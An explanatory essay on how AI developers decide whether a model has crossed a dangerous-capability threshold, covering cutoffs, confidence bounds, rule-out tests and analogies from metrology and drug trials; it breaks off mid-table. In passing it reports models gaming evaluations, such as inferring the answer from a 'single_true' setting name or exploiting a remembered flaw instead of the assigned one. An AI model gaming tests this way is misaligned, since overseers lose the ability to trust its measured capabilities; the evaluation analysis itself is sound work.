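# How frontier AI reports state whether a model has crossed a capability threshold when the evidence is uncertain

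## How test scores become a threshold verdict

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for abilities that could contribute to death or damage on a very large scale. The tests mainly cover help with biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and the automation of AI research. Each company has a safety framework, a standing policy that sets out in advance levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, and the safeguards that go with each. With a major release, the company publishes a system card, a report that gives the test results and the company's safety conclusions. These conclusions include a determination, which is the company's verdict on whether the model has reached a threshold.

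The verdict determines how tightly the company must guard the model and sometimes whether it may keep developing it. The evidence is indirect. Companies can't hand a model to a novice and wait to see whether they build a weapon, so they test the model on question sets and exercises that resemble parts of that work, and judge from the scores whether it has crossed the threshold.

### From policy to verdict

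A capability threshold starts as a description in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it can give people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold, CB-1, for a model that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A harder threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons and whether the model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that such a project would otherwise have to recruit. These definitions all describe what people could do with the model, and none mentions a test score.

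To turn a capability threshold into something measurable, a developer needs a theory of what currently stops people from causing the harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's account of common practice, describes several approaches. The one that takes the least work is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough to release. A developer can also pick a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck and test whether the model supplies it. If it doesn't, the risk stays low, provided the experts picked the right bottleneck. A developer can avoid that assumption by simulating a long stretch of the attack, with some participants using the model and others working without it, but this takes far more people and time.

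In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI hypothesised that novices in biology are held back mostly by a lack of laboratory skill, especially the unwritten know-how needed to work out why an experiment failed. It tested that skill with four question sets, each a proxy evaluation, meaning a safer test that stands in for the dangerous task.

The developer then picks an evaluation cutoff for each proxy, the score it will take as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. (OpenAI calls this cutoff an "indicative threshold", which is easy to confuse with the capability threshold itself.) One of the four sets consists of 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk. SecureBio gave questions to 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its cutoff at 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. Anthropic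 uses the same test, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 marked a result as notable if it matched the experts' average. A model that scored 27% would therefore pass Anthropic's cutoff and miss OpenAI's, even though its ability to help a novice make a weapon would be the same.

Some tests have no human score to use as a cutoff. One of OpenAI's newer tests asks a model to predict how mutations change the behaviour of a human protein, as a stand-in for some of the skills needed to design a pathogen. OpenAI wrote that setting a cutoff for this test was difficult, and chose a preliminary figure after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

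A capability threshold is a claim about what a model can do in the world, and a cutoff is a test score that someone has judged to be a sign of that capability. A model can pass the cutoff without reaching the threshold if the test is easier than the real task, or reach the threshold but fail the test if the developer did not draw out its full ability. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks with a cutoff of 0.80, and concluded from this and its other evidence only that the model "may cross" CB-1. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of the same model with its safeguards removed scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its manipulation thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets.

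Anthropic then weighs the automated test results alongside evidence from panels of experts who try to misuse the model, uplift trials (which compare how well people do a task with and without the model) and outside assessments. In its policy, the company admits that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will determine the verdict.

OpenAI and Anthropic both specify who makes the final decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends safeguards, top management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for the model's release.

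OpenAI cannot deploy a model it rates High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. For Critical models, its 2025 framework called for a halt to further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its coming model, Astra, might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity, which meant the halt might apply. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was already rewriting the framework. Developers can also add restrictions that a verdict doesn't require. Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 but still restricted access to its more advanced biology abilities.

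### What luck does to a score

Suppose a model can correctly answer exactly half of all the questions in a field, and its developer tests it on 100 of them drawn at random. The model will get exactly 50 right only about 8% of the time. It will get 55 or more right about 18% of the time, and 45 or fewer just as often. This variation, which comes only from which questions were drawn, is called sampling error. For a test of *n* questions and a true success rate *p*, its typical size is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or five percentage points. Halving the error takes four times as many questions, because *n* is under the square root.

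The developer sees only the score and has to estimate the true rate from it, usually with a confidence interval. This is a range around the score, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests, commonly 95%. For a score of 50 out of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%.

Suppose the developer sets its cutoff at 55, and assume, generously, that the cutoff is perfect, so that a model has reached the capability threshold if, and only if, its true rate is 55% or more. Our model, at 50%, has not reached it. In the 18% of cases where it scores 55 or more, the developer declares the threshold reached, which is a false alarm. A model with a true rate of 60% has reached the threshold but will score under 55 about 13% of the time. If the developer then declares it below the threshold, that is a missed crossing.

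False alarms cost money and annoy legitimate users with unnecessary restrictions. A missed crossing means that a dangerous model is released without the safeguards meant for it. The developer can make one error less likely by making the other more likely. If it acts at a score of 50 instead of 55, leaving a safety margin of five points, the chance of missing the 60% model falls below 2%, but the chance of a false alarm on the 50% model rises to 54%. Reducing both errors at once requires more questions or better ones.

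The numbers in the example are realistic. The four biology sets in the OpenAI card range from 60 to 322 questions, and on 60 questions a score near 50% has an interval of roughly 13 points either way. Updating a test can also erase or reverse small differences between models. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology test, the score of Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and that of Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not think the differences were meaningful.

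If the developer in the invented case accepts at most a 5% chance of a mistake in either direction, a score of 64 or more is enough to conclude that the true rate is above 55%, and a score of 46 or less is enough to conclude that it is below. Scores from 47 to 63 support neither conclusion. A developer whose model scores 50 can truthfully report that the test did not show the model to be above the cutoff, but not that the test showed it to be below. The phrase "below threshold" can be used for either claim.

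### What the verdict phrases assert

System cards use a handful of stock phrases for determinations, and they commit the developer to different things.

A developer that says a model "meets" a capability threshold is claiming that the model has the capability. OpenAI wrote that Astra "meets our Critical threshold" in cybersecurity, which means roughly that the model, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding the steps. A developer can support such a claim by demonstrating the capability. OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack a widely used web browser and intervened only for safety and to check results. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. This is strong evidence, but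 concluding that Astra can attack "many" systems still requires an inference from the targets tried. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

"Does not reach" is an equally strong claim in the other direction, at least if read literally. OpenAI wrote that Astra "does not reach our High threshold" for AI self-improvement. A demonstration cannot establish this, because a model's failure may reflect clumsy prompting or too little time, and OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do. To justify a rule-out, a determination that the evidence is strong enough to place the model below the threshold, a developer has to explain what the model lacks. Anthropic did this for CB-2 by pointing to Mythos 5.1's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and tendency to make mistakes that only an expert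 would catch. It added that no expert reviewer had yet scored any model as the equal of a world-leading specialist. In the card's opening summary, Anthropic said it held this judgement with some uncertainty.

When a developer says it will "treat" a model as having crossed a threshold, it is describing what it will do. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. The next sentence says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. That doesn't contradict the decision, which was about safeguards. Whether a model has crossed the threshold also becomes somewhat less urgent once the safeguards are running, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may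 spend less time on the question in such cases.

Developers do not always distinguish between treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold and judging that it has. In the Astra card, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as High in biology as a precaution, after it scored above the cutoff on three of the four tests, and that laboratory studies might change the conclusion. A few paragraphs earlier, OpenAI had listed Astra as a model that reaches High. Anthropic's summary for Mythos 5.1 also made a firmer claim than the detailed section supports. In the summary, Anthropic judged that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed section it wrote that the question was difficult to answer with full confidence and that it had treated earlier, weaker models as CB-1 out of caution.

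"Cannot rule out" means that the developer lacks the evidence to claim the model is safely below the threshold. It does not mean that the model has crossed the threshold, or even that it probably has. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", then strengthened the wording to "meets" in the system card, published on 3 September. A developer may also act on the uncertainty alone. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

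The phrase a developer uses depends partly on how confident it wants to be before saying a model is below the threshold. Suppose two companies see identical results and both put the chance of a crossing at 10%. One writes "does not reach" whenever that chance is under 50%. The other requires 95% confidence to say the same, so it writes "cannot rule out". Their customers may get very different safeguards as a result.

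There are roughly three views on how developers should reach these verdicts. Supporters of fixed statistical rules want the developer to write down before testing which scores lead to which verdict and what chance of error it accepts. With the 5% tolerance above, the invented score of 50 against a cutoff of 55 would not count as a rule-out. Others want experts to judge the evidence as a whole, weighing the 50 alongside the red-teaming, the uplift trials and the known faults of the test. Under precaution by default, the developer treats the threshold as reached and applies the safeguards until it can show that the model is below it. These approaches overlap, since a fixed rule still needs a default for scores in the middle, and precaution still needs some standard for what counts as showing that the model is below the threshold.

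## The case for statistical decision rules fixed in advance

If a developer published its decision rule before testing a model, anyone with the scores could work out the verdict, and the developer couldn't change the standard after seeing the results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares AI testing today with early drug approvals, when a small trial with no observed side effects counted as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, drug approval came to require trials large enough to detect the harm, with plans registered beforehand. Kaur thinks AI developers could do the same now, because they can calculate what a test of a given size can establish before they run it.

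### Why the score alone is not enough

The simplest fixed rule compares the score with the cutoff. Take again a test of 100 questions with a cutoff of 55, and a model whose true success rate is exactly 55%. The model has reached the cutoff, but it will score 54 or lower about 46% of the time, and the developer will then call it "below". A longer test doesn't help with this model, which would still score under the cutoff about half the time on 10,000 questions. Extra questions help only with models whose true rate is some distance from the cutoff.

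Factories have the same problem. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) studies the common practice of approving a production process if its estimated quality index reaches a set value. A process whose true index is exactly at that value has roughly a 50% chance of approval, so it can pass on one sample and fail on the next even though the process hasn't changed.

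### Starting from the assumption that the threshold is reached

The alternative is to start from the opposite assumption. The developer presumes that the model has reached the threshold, and gives up that presumption only if the score would be very surprising were it true. To do this it calculates an upper confidence bound, *U*, the highest true success rate that is still compatible with the score at a stated confidence level. With a cutoff *c* and a safety margin *m*, the developer rules the threshold out only if

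*U* < *c* − *m*.

If *U* is a 95% bound, the developer will wrongly rule out a model whose true rate is exactly *c* − *m* at most about 5% of the time, and a model at the cutoff *c* less often. On the 100-question test, a five-point margin lowers the highest score that rules a model out from 46 to 41. A model with a true rate of 55% would score 41 or less about 0.3% of the time.

The bound accounts for chance in which questions the developer drew, and it tightens as the test gets longer. Even a developer with a very long test needs the margin to cover errors that more questions cannot reduce, such as weak elicitation.

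A complete rule also needs a third outcome for inconclusive scores. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026), a recent example from outside the field of dangerous capabilities, describes a small language model whose outputs a separate system either releases or withholds. A rule sealed before testing was used to judge how often that system releases a wrong output. The rule allows three outcomes, so that a handful of releases won't count as either success or failure. Even with no wrong releases, it required at least 59 releases to support the stronger of two claims and 29 to support the weaker. Those are the smallest numbers of releases at which a perfect record puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate below 5% and 10%, respectively.

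The usual 5% tolerance is only a convention. Jiang and Yang show how to derive one from the losses caused by the two possible mistakes. If *A* is the loss from approving something bad and *R* is the loss from rejecting something good, the best policy is to approve only when the probability that it is bad is at most *R*/(*A* + *R*). If a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should declare the model below the threshold only when the probability that it has crossed is at most 5%. If a missed crossing is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. This is the probability that the particular model has crossed, given all the evidence, which is not quite the same as a test's error rate. A developer that thinks missing a bioweapons capability is thousands of times worse than adding unnecessary safeguards has no good reason to use a tolerance as high as 5%.

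### Guard bands and drug trials

Laboratories that test waste water for mercury also have to decide whether an uncertain reading exceeds a legal limit, and metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard method for doing so. JCGM 106, a guide from an international committee on measurement (JCGM, 2012), defines a decision rule as a "documented rule that describes how measurement uncertainty will be accounted for" when a laboratory accepts or rejects an item.

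Comparing the reading directly with the limit is allowed. The guide calls this simple acceptance, or shared risk, because the maker and the buyer share the consequences of mistakes. It puts the chance of a wrong decision at up to 50% for readings very close to the limit. The measurement must usually also be precise enough. In one example, the uncertainty can be no more than a third of the error the rules permit.

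The stricter method is guarded acceptance, in which the laboratory moves its own limit inside the legal one by a guard band of width *w* = *rU*. *U* is twice the standard uncertainty of the measurement (not the upper bound from the test above), and *r* is usually 1. If the legal limit is 10 nanograms per litre and the standard uncertainty is 0.5, the laboratory accepts only readings up to 9. If errors are normally distributed, a sample that reads exactly 9 has a 2.3% chance of being over the legal limit, and the chance is smaller for lower readings.

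The band can also go on the other side of the limit. JCGM gives the example of police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. If their radar is accurate to 2% and the limit is 100 km/h, they should ticket only from about 107 km/h. A developer that calls its model "below" unless the score is clearly above the cutoff gives the model the same benefit of the doubt as the driver. Under the rule-out test, the developer could call the model "below" only if the score were clearly below the cutoff, as in the waste water example.

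Drug regulators reverse the presumption in a similar way. A company often can't ethically give patients a placebo when a working treatment exists, so it compares the new drug with the old one. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) tells companies to start from the assumption that the new drug is worse by at least a margin *M*, which they specify in advance. They can reject that assumption only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is below *M*, which limits the chance of wrongly rejecting it to 2.5%. In one of the agency's illustrations, the two drugs perform identically in the trial, but the interval is so wide that its upper end exceeds *M*, so the company can't reject the assumption.

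The FDA warns in the same guidance that if the old drug happened not to work in a particular trial, a similar result for the new drug does not show that it works. It calls a trial's ability to reveal a real difference "assay sensitivity". An AI developer likewise needs some reason to believe that a dangerous model would have scored high under the same test conditions.

FDA's earlier guidance, *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), covers drug safety, which the 2016 guidance doesn't, and is perhaps the closest precedent for a capability verdict. It required a company with a new diabetes drug to show, before applying for approval, that the upper 95% bound on the relative risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events was below 1.8. If the bound was between 1.3 and 1.8, the agency could approve the drug but would generally require another trial afterwards to show that the bound was under 1.3. If it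 was below 1.3, a further trial was generally unnecessary. The agency added that a bound under 1.8 would not be reassuring if the best estimate of the relative risk was 1.5.

The FDA later proposed dropping the requirement that every such drug rule out a specific degree of risk. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, quoted an FDA official as saying that companies following the old recommendations had shown that the new drugs carried no excess risk of this kind. The fixed numerical rule thus produced evidence the agency found useful, and the agency could still replace the rule when its concerns changed.

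### What the rule gives for ProtocolQA

One result in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is close enough to its cutoff to show what the rule-out test adds. ProtocolQA has 108 short-answer questions. Each describes a published laboratory procedure that contains a serious error, gives the failed result, and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI gave the questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and set the cutoff at the 80th percentile of their scores, 54%. Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% if refusals are counted as correct answers. This was the only one of the four biology tests for the High threshold on which OpenAI put Astra below the cutoff.

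The adjusted score corresponds to 49 correct answers out of 108, which is 8.6 points under the 54% cutoff. The one-sided 95% upper bound, calculated with the Wilson interval, is about 53.3%, so OpenAI could rule out a true rate of 54% if it accepted a 5% error tolerance and required no safety margin. Under the FDA's convention, which uses the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval, the bound is about 54.8%, and OpenAI could not rule out that rate.

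One more correct answer would have changed the result under the looser convention too, since 50 out of 108 gives a bound of about 54.2%. A safety margin of one percentage point would also have changed it.

The unadjusted score passes either way, with upper bounds of about 49% and 51%. But the adjusted score is the right one for a rule-out, because a model that refuses a question may well know the answer. (The unadjusted 41.36% isn't a whole number of questions out of 108, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs. Extra runs even out the randomness in a model's answers, but they don't add questions.)

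The choice of interval matters on tests this small. The textbook formula takes the score plus or minus about two standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked it on 80,000 simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions, using made-up models with known success rates. At 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question wrong, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if nothing were uncertain. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones did much better. Clopper–Pearson is more cautious than it needs to be, and for Astra it gives a one-sided bound of about 53.7%, still just under the cutoff.

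Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated tests with fewer than 100 items and warns against another popular method, the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items. When another AI model grades open-ended answers, researchers often check it against human graders, find high agreement and then treat its scores as human scores. Arawjo found that this inflates false positives, and that for many measures of agreement the risk is greatest when agreement looks almost perfect. The remedy is to have humans grade a sample, use it to estimate the AI grader's bias and correct the results. A grading error could easily decide a rule-out that depends on a single answer out of 108.

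The cutoff is also uncertain, because OpenAI estimated the 80th percentile of a population of scientists from a sample of 19. A 96% confidence interval for that percentile runs from the 12th-lowest expert score to the highest. Another 19 scientists could have produced a noticeably different cutoff, and the rule-out would fail if the cutoff were one point lower. Metrologists avoid this difficulty because JCGM treats the legal limit as a fixed constant. OpenAI could also declare 54% to be the limit, which would make the rule clear but wouldn't justify the choice of 54%.

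### How many questions a rule-out needs

A developer can work out beforehand how long a test must be. It needs to choose an error tolerance and the power it wants, which is the chance of successfully ruling out the threshold when the model really is below it. The approximate number of questions is

*n* = (*z*ₐ + *z*_b)² *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*².

Here *d* is the gap between the model's true rate *p* and *c* − *m*, the level the developer wants to rule out. For a 5% tolerance, *z*ₐ is 1.645, and for 80% power, *z*_b is 0.84. With *p* near 50%, confirming a gap of five percentage points takes about 618 questions.

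With 108 questions, the smallest gap OpenAI can confirm with 80% power is about 12 points, so Astra's true rate would have to be about 42% or lower for OpenAI to have an 80% chance of ruling out 54%. If the true rate is the 45.37% that Astra scored, OpenAI would rule out 54% again only slightly more than half the time with a fresh set of 108 questions. With 60 questions, the smallest gap OpenAI could confirm is about 16 points when the true rate is near 50%.

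Expert-written questions are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention a collection of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million, so a developer may reasonably be reluctant to commission 600 virology questions. Long tests are easier to build when the answers come from laboratory data. For its Critical threshold, OpenAI asks models to predict how well 1,100 variants of a virus shell will assemble. Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the measured results, below the cutoff of 0.600. If we treat the variants as independent, the one-sided upper bound is about 0.57, which rules out reaching the cutoff more clearly than the ProtocolQA result does.

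Sometimes the developer is looking for an event that should never happen, such as a model giving usable help with a weapon. Kaur calculates that 299 attempts without a harmful answer are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, with a 5% tolerance for error. Testing becomes impractical for much rarer harms. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with twice the harm rate of the other. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 attempts without a harmful answer can't halve the odds in favour of the higher-rate hypothesis.

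A better test can provide enough evidence when a longer one cannot. Kaur finds that if an attack works 90% of the time on a dangerous model and 10% of the time on a safe one, a single failed attempt is as informative as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harm in an ordinary test where harm would occur once in 1,000 tries. The attack is informative because its two success rates differ, and an attack that worked 90% of the time on both kinds of model couldn't distinguish them.

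### Related questions, several tests, many models

All these calculations assume that the answers to different questions are independent. TroubleshootingBench, another of OpenAI's biology tests, has 156 questions, three on each of 52 laboratory protocols. A model that understands a protocol will tend to do well on all three. If the correlation between answers about the same protocol is *ρ*, the test gives as much information as 156/(1 + 2*ρ*) independent questions. That is about 98 if *ρ* is 0.3, and 52 if the three answers always agree.

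This makes no difference for Astra, whose unadjusted score was 48.44% against a cutoff of 36.4%. Even if the test counts as only 52 questions, the one-sided lower bound is about 37%. It would matter for a score closer to the cutoff. Statisticians usually correct for such groups by widening the standard error, but in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues that correction was also unreliable on small tests. They recommend a Bayesian model that accounts for how difficulty varies between groups.

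A developer with several tests also has to decide in advance how to combine them. Suppose it has four, each with a 5% error tolerance, and will declare the model below the threshold only if all four rule out a crossing. The chance of missing a crossing stays at 5% or less, because if the model is over the cutoff on even one test, that test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly ruling it out. But false alarms become common. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, a model that is below all four cutoffs has only a 41% chance of being declared below the threshold.

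If ruling out one of the four cutoffs is enough, a model exactly at all four has about a 19% chance of scoring low enough to rule out at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error tolerance by the number of tests, which gives 1.25% for each. The ProtocolQA result would not rule out its cutoff at that level.

How to combine the test results depends on what the tests measure. If each test covers a different step that an attacker must complete, one clear failure could be enough to conclude that the model is below the threshold. OpenAI's four tests all concern the same supposed bottleneck, skill in laboratory work, so a low score on one is only weak evidence against the capability when the other three are high. OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as High was therefore sensible. The card doesn't state what OpenAI would have concluded if only one or two of the four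 scores had been above the cutoff, which a fixed rule would have to specify.

Repeated testing makes it more likely that a harmful update will pass by chance. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) simulates a company that tests up to 100 candidate updates, all slightly worse than its standard permits, and releases one if any passes a test with a 5% error tolerance. With 100 candidates, the company released a harmful update 97.5% of the time. The Bonferroni correction reduced that to 3.0%. Alternatively, a company can use separate data to pick one candidate and run the final test only on that one.

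The simulated candidates were independent, whereas successive versions of a real model are closely related, so the true inflation is probably smaller, though it could still be large. A developer that releases ten models, each exactly at the cutoff, and accepts a 5% risk of missing a crossing each time has a 40% chance of missing at least one if the results are independent.

Other methods accumulate evidence across attempts, so a developer can check it after each one without losing control of the error rate. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) applies one such method to systems that generate answers and check them. It also notes that a system that never releases anything would make no false releases. Likewise, a capability rule that always returned "cannot rule out" would never miss a crossing, so a developer needs to publish the rule's power along with its error tolerance.

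### Amazon's threshold criteria

In July 2026, researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights published a detailed rule of this general kind and the results of using it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) assesses whether a model makes non-experts better at planning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. It divides that question into three groups of "Threshold Exceedance Criteria".

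The first group defines the participants, who must have only a little relevant education. For biology, they must have taken at least one college course in the life sciences but not completed a degree. The nuclear part had no minimum. The second group defines the threat. Plans must cover the main stages of an attack, from getting materials to using the weapon, and the weapons must be capable of causing mass casualties, which the researchers set at 100 or more.

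The third group contains four criteria about the model. The central one is material uplift, meaning that the model improves plans beyond what people can manage with public tools. The other three are whether its instructions reach expert level, whether it gives any usable technical guidance, and whether the resulting plans are reliable enough to work.

More than 2,000 people registered for the trial, and 527 produced usable results. The researchers divided them into three groups in each domain:

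- Group A planned an attack on the first day using only ordinary internet search, and revised the plan with the model's help on the second day.
- Group B planned on the first day without the model and then stopped.
- Group C planned on the first day with the model.

Comparing C with the first-day plans of A and B measures "generative" uplift, the model's help in writing a plan from scratch. Comparing A's two versions measures "revisionist" uplift, its help in improving an existing plan. Sixty-seven experts rated the plans' accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which plans had involved the model. Each plan received four to six ratings.

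The overall verdict was positive only if the results met all four criteria. For material uplift, at least one measure had to show a difference in both comparisons that was statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the measure's range. For expert-level instruction, experts had to rate at least 10% of the sampled work as equal to an expert's. For usable guidance, more than 70% of the plans made with the model had to involve at least one piece of technical instruction. For reliability, the experts' average estimates of success had to exceed the success rates of known past plots.

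| Domain | Material uplift | Rated expert-level | Chance of delivery (cutoff) | Chance of mass casualties (cutoff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

The model gave usable guidance in at least 96% of cases in every domain, so this criterion didn't distinguish between the domains. Only the radiological domain met all four criteria. Amazon added training data aimed at the problem, updated its content filters and repeated the test. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

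The framework gives a developer much less room to reinterpret its results afterwards, which was one of its purposes. But researchers start by assuming no uplift and require strong evidence to conclude otherwise, the reverse of a rule-out test. A small or noisy trial will therefore tend to produce the verdict "no material uplift" whether or not the model is dangerous. The Bonferroni correction and the requirement to meet every criterion add to this tendency by making uplift harder to find. Among the earlier trials listed in the paper, a RAND study with 15 teams found no significant uplift, and an OpenAI trial with 100 people found at most a mild effect that was not significant after correction. Neither result rules out an uplift large enough to matter.

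If the model's true uplift on a measure is exactly 10% of the range, the trial's result will still fall below the 10% requirement by chance about half the time, before any of the other conditions apply.

There are problems in the other direction too. Group A had four extra hours on the second day, and no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the revisionist uplift may come from the extra time. The reliability cutoffs also rest on very few events. The 7% figure for radiological delivery comes from 3 successes in 42 known plots, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19%. The model's 23% is above that range. For biological mass casualties, no historical attack had 100 victims, so the researchers used the 4 plots out of 89 that had at least 10. The interval for that rate is about 2% to 11%, which includes the model's 2.6%.

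Amazon could use the same data to test whether it can rule out a threshold crossing. It would calculate the upper confidence bound on the uplift for each measure and declare the model below the threshold only if every bound were under 10% of the range. The phrase "no material uplift" is not enough to tell whether the biological result would pass this test.

### The objection that such rules give false precision

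A fixed statistical rule can easily look absurd near its cutoff. ProtocolQA's upper bound is 53.3% and its cutoff is 54%, yet nobody believes that the danger of a biological attack changes between those two figures. The rule also depends on judgement. Someone chose the 80th percentile rather than the 70th, and 95% confidence, and the link between fixing laboratory protocols and building a weapon is an expert guess. Gupta and colleagues also chose their 10% and 70% cutoffs after discussion with experts. Adding a statistical test could make such choices seem better founded than they are.

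The interval also measures uncertainty in the score, not in the danger. Manufacturing has a similar problem, even though its measurements are far better. *Nonlinear Amplification of Finite-Sample Uncertainty in Capability-Based Decisions* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) shows that small errors in a quality index turn into much larger errors in the defect rate it is supposed to represent. The paper proposes keeping the fixed rule but approving a process only if its lower confidence bound reaches the required value, with samples large enough to make the decision reliable. That works because engineers know how the index and the defect rate are related, whereas nobody has a comparable formula for converting a ProtocolQA score into a probability of catastrophe.

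I don't think this defeats the case for fixed rules, but it does narrow it.

 

A developer that compares a score with a cutoff relies on the same guesses whether or not it calculates an interval. The calculation adds only an allowance for chance, the one source of error whose size is known. A fixed rule still requires judgement. JCGM accepts that designing one is often not purely technical, because it depends on costs and risks. But the developer makes its judgements before it knows which verdict they will produce, and critics can challenge those judgements then.

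The objection is a good reason not to treat a successful rule-out as sufficient. Besides an adequate sample, Kaur requires that the test resemble real use and that passing it reflect a general property of the model rather than familiarity with that kind of question. A rule-out on ProtocolQA meets neither requirement by itself. A failed rule-out is easier to interpret. If luck alone could explain a score under the cutoff, the developer can't cite that score as evidence that the model is below the threshold and needs to find evidence elsewhere.

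## The case for judging the evidence as a whole

A developer that looks beyond its test scores will sometimes find evidence that contradicts them. One of the biology tests in the card for GPT-6 Astra gave the model five designs for a protein meant to attach to a particular spot on a target. The model had to pick out the only design that had worked in the laboratory, without being told how many had. OpenAI had set the cutoff at 30%. Astra scored 0.0%, and so did a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI uses for topics that its ordinary models refuse to discuss. Less than three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6 models had designed proteins themselves, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets.

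Under the rule-out test, that zero would be one of the most decisive results in the card. If each of the 492 binding sites in the dataset supplied one question, the upper bound on Astra's true success rate would be about 0.6%. But picking one design at random each time would give the right answer 20% of the time, so the zero probably reflects how Astra answered, perhaps by naming several designs, more than its knowledge of proteins. OpenAI found another fault by reading transcripts. Some earlier versions of the model had inferred that exactly one design was correct from a setting name in the test software that included "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test.

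Choosing between designs is not the same task as producing them, and a protein that attaches to a target is very different from a pathogen. But an expert who knew all this would give the score of zero very little weight, which a rule based only on scores doesn't allow.

OpenAI retired a second test for a different reason. Models had to design DNA sequences that certain proteins would bind to strongly, and other AI models graded the designs by predicting the binding. Astra beat a free design tool in 11% of cases, far below the cutoff of 90%. OpenAI was concerned that a future model might score higher either because it was better at biology or because it had learned to copy the graders' mistakes, and nobody could tell which from the score.

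Tests also stop being useful when models score too high on them to be told apart. OpenAI dropped the cybersecurity tests it had used for the High threshold for this reason. One replacement, ExploitBench, asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra got full marks even at its lowest effort setting. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI warned that the scores might be inflated and also relied on newer tests, attacks supervised by its own experts, and outside testing. In the outside testing, Irregular found that Astra could solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

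### The eight tests behind Astra's biology verdicts

OpenAI used four tests to assess whether Astra was High in biology and four others to assess whether it was Critical. Figures in brackets count refusals as correct answers. Where OpenAI reported Critical-level test scores for both the ordinary and the helpful-only model, the table gives the better one.

| Test | Cutoff | Where the cutoff came from | Astra's score |
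|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | | | |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 80th percentile of experts (36 took the test) | 55.8% (63.1%) |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 80th percentile of experts (19) | 41.4% (45.4%) |
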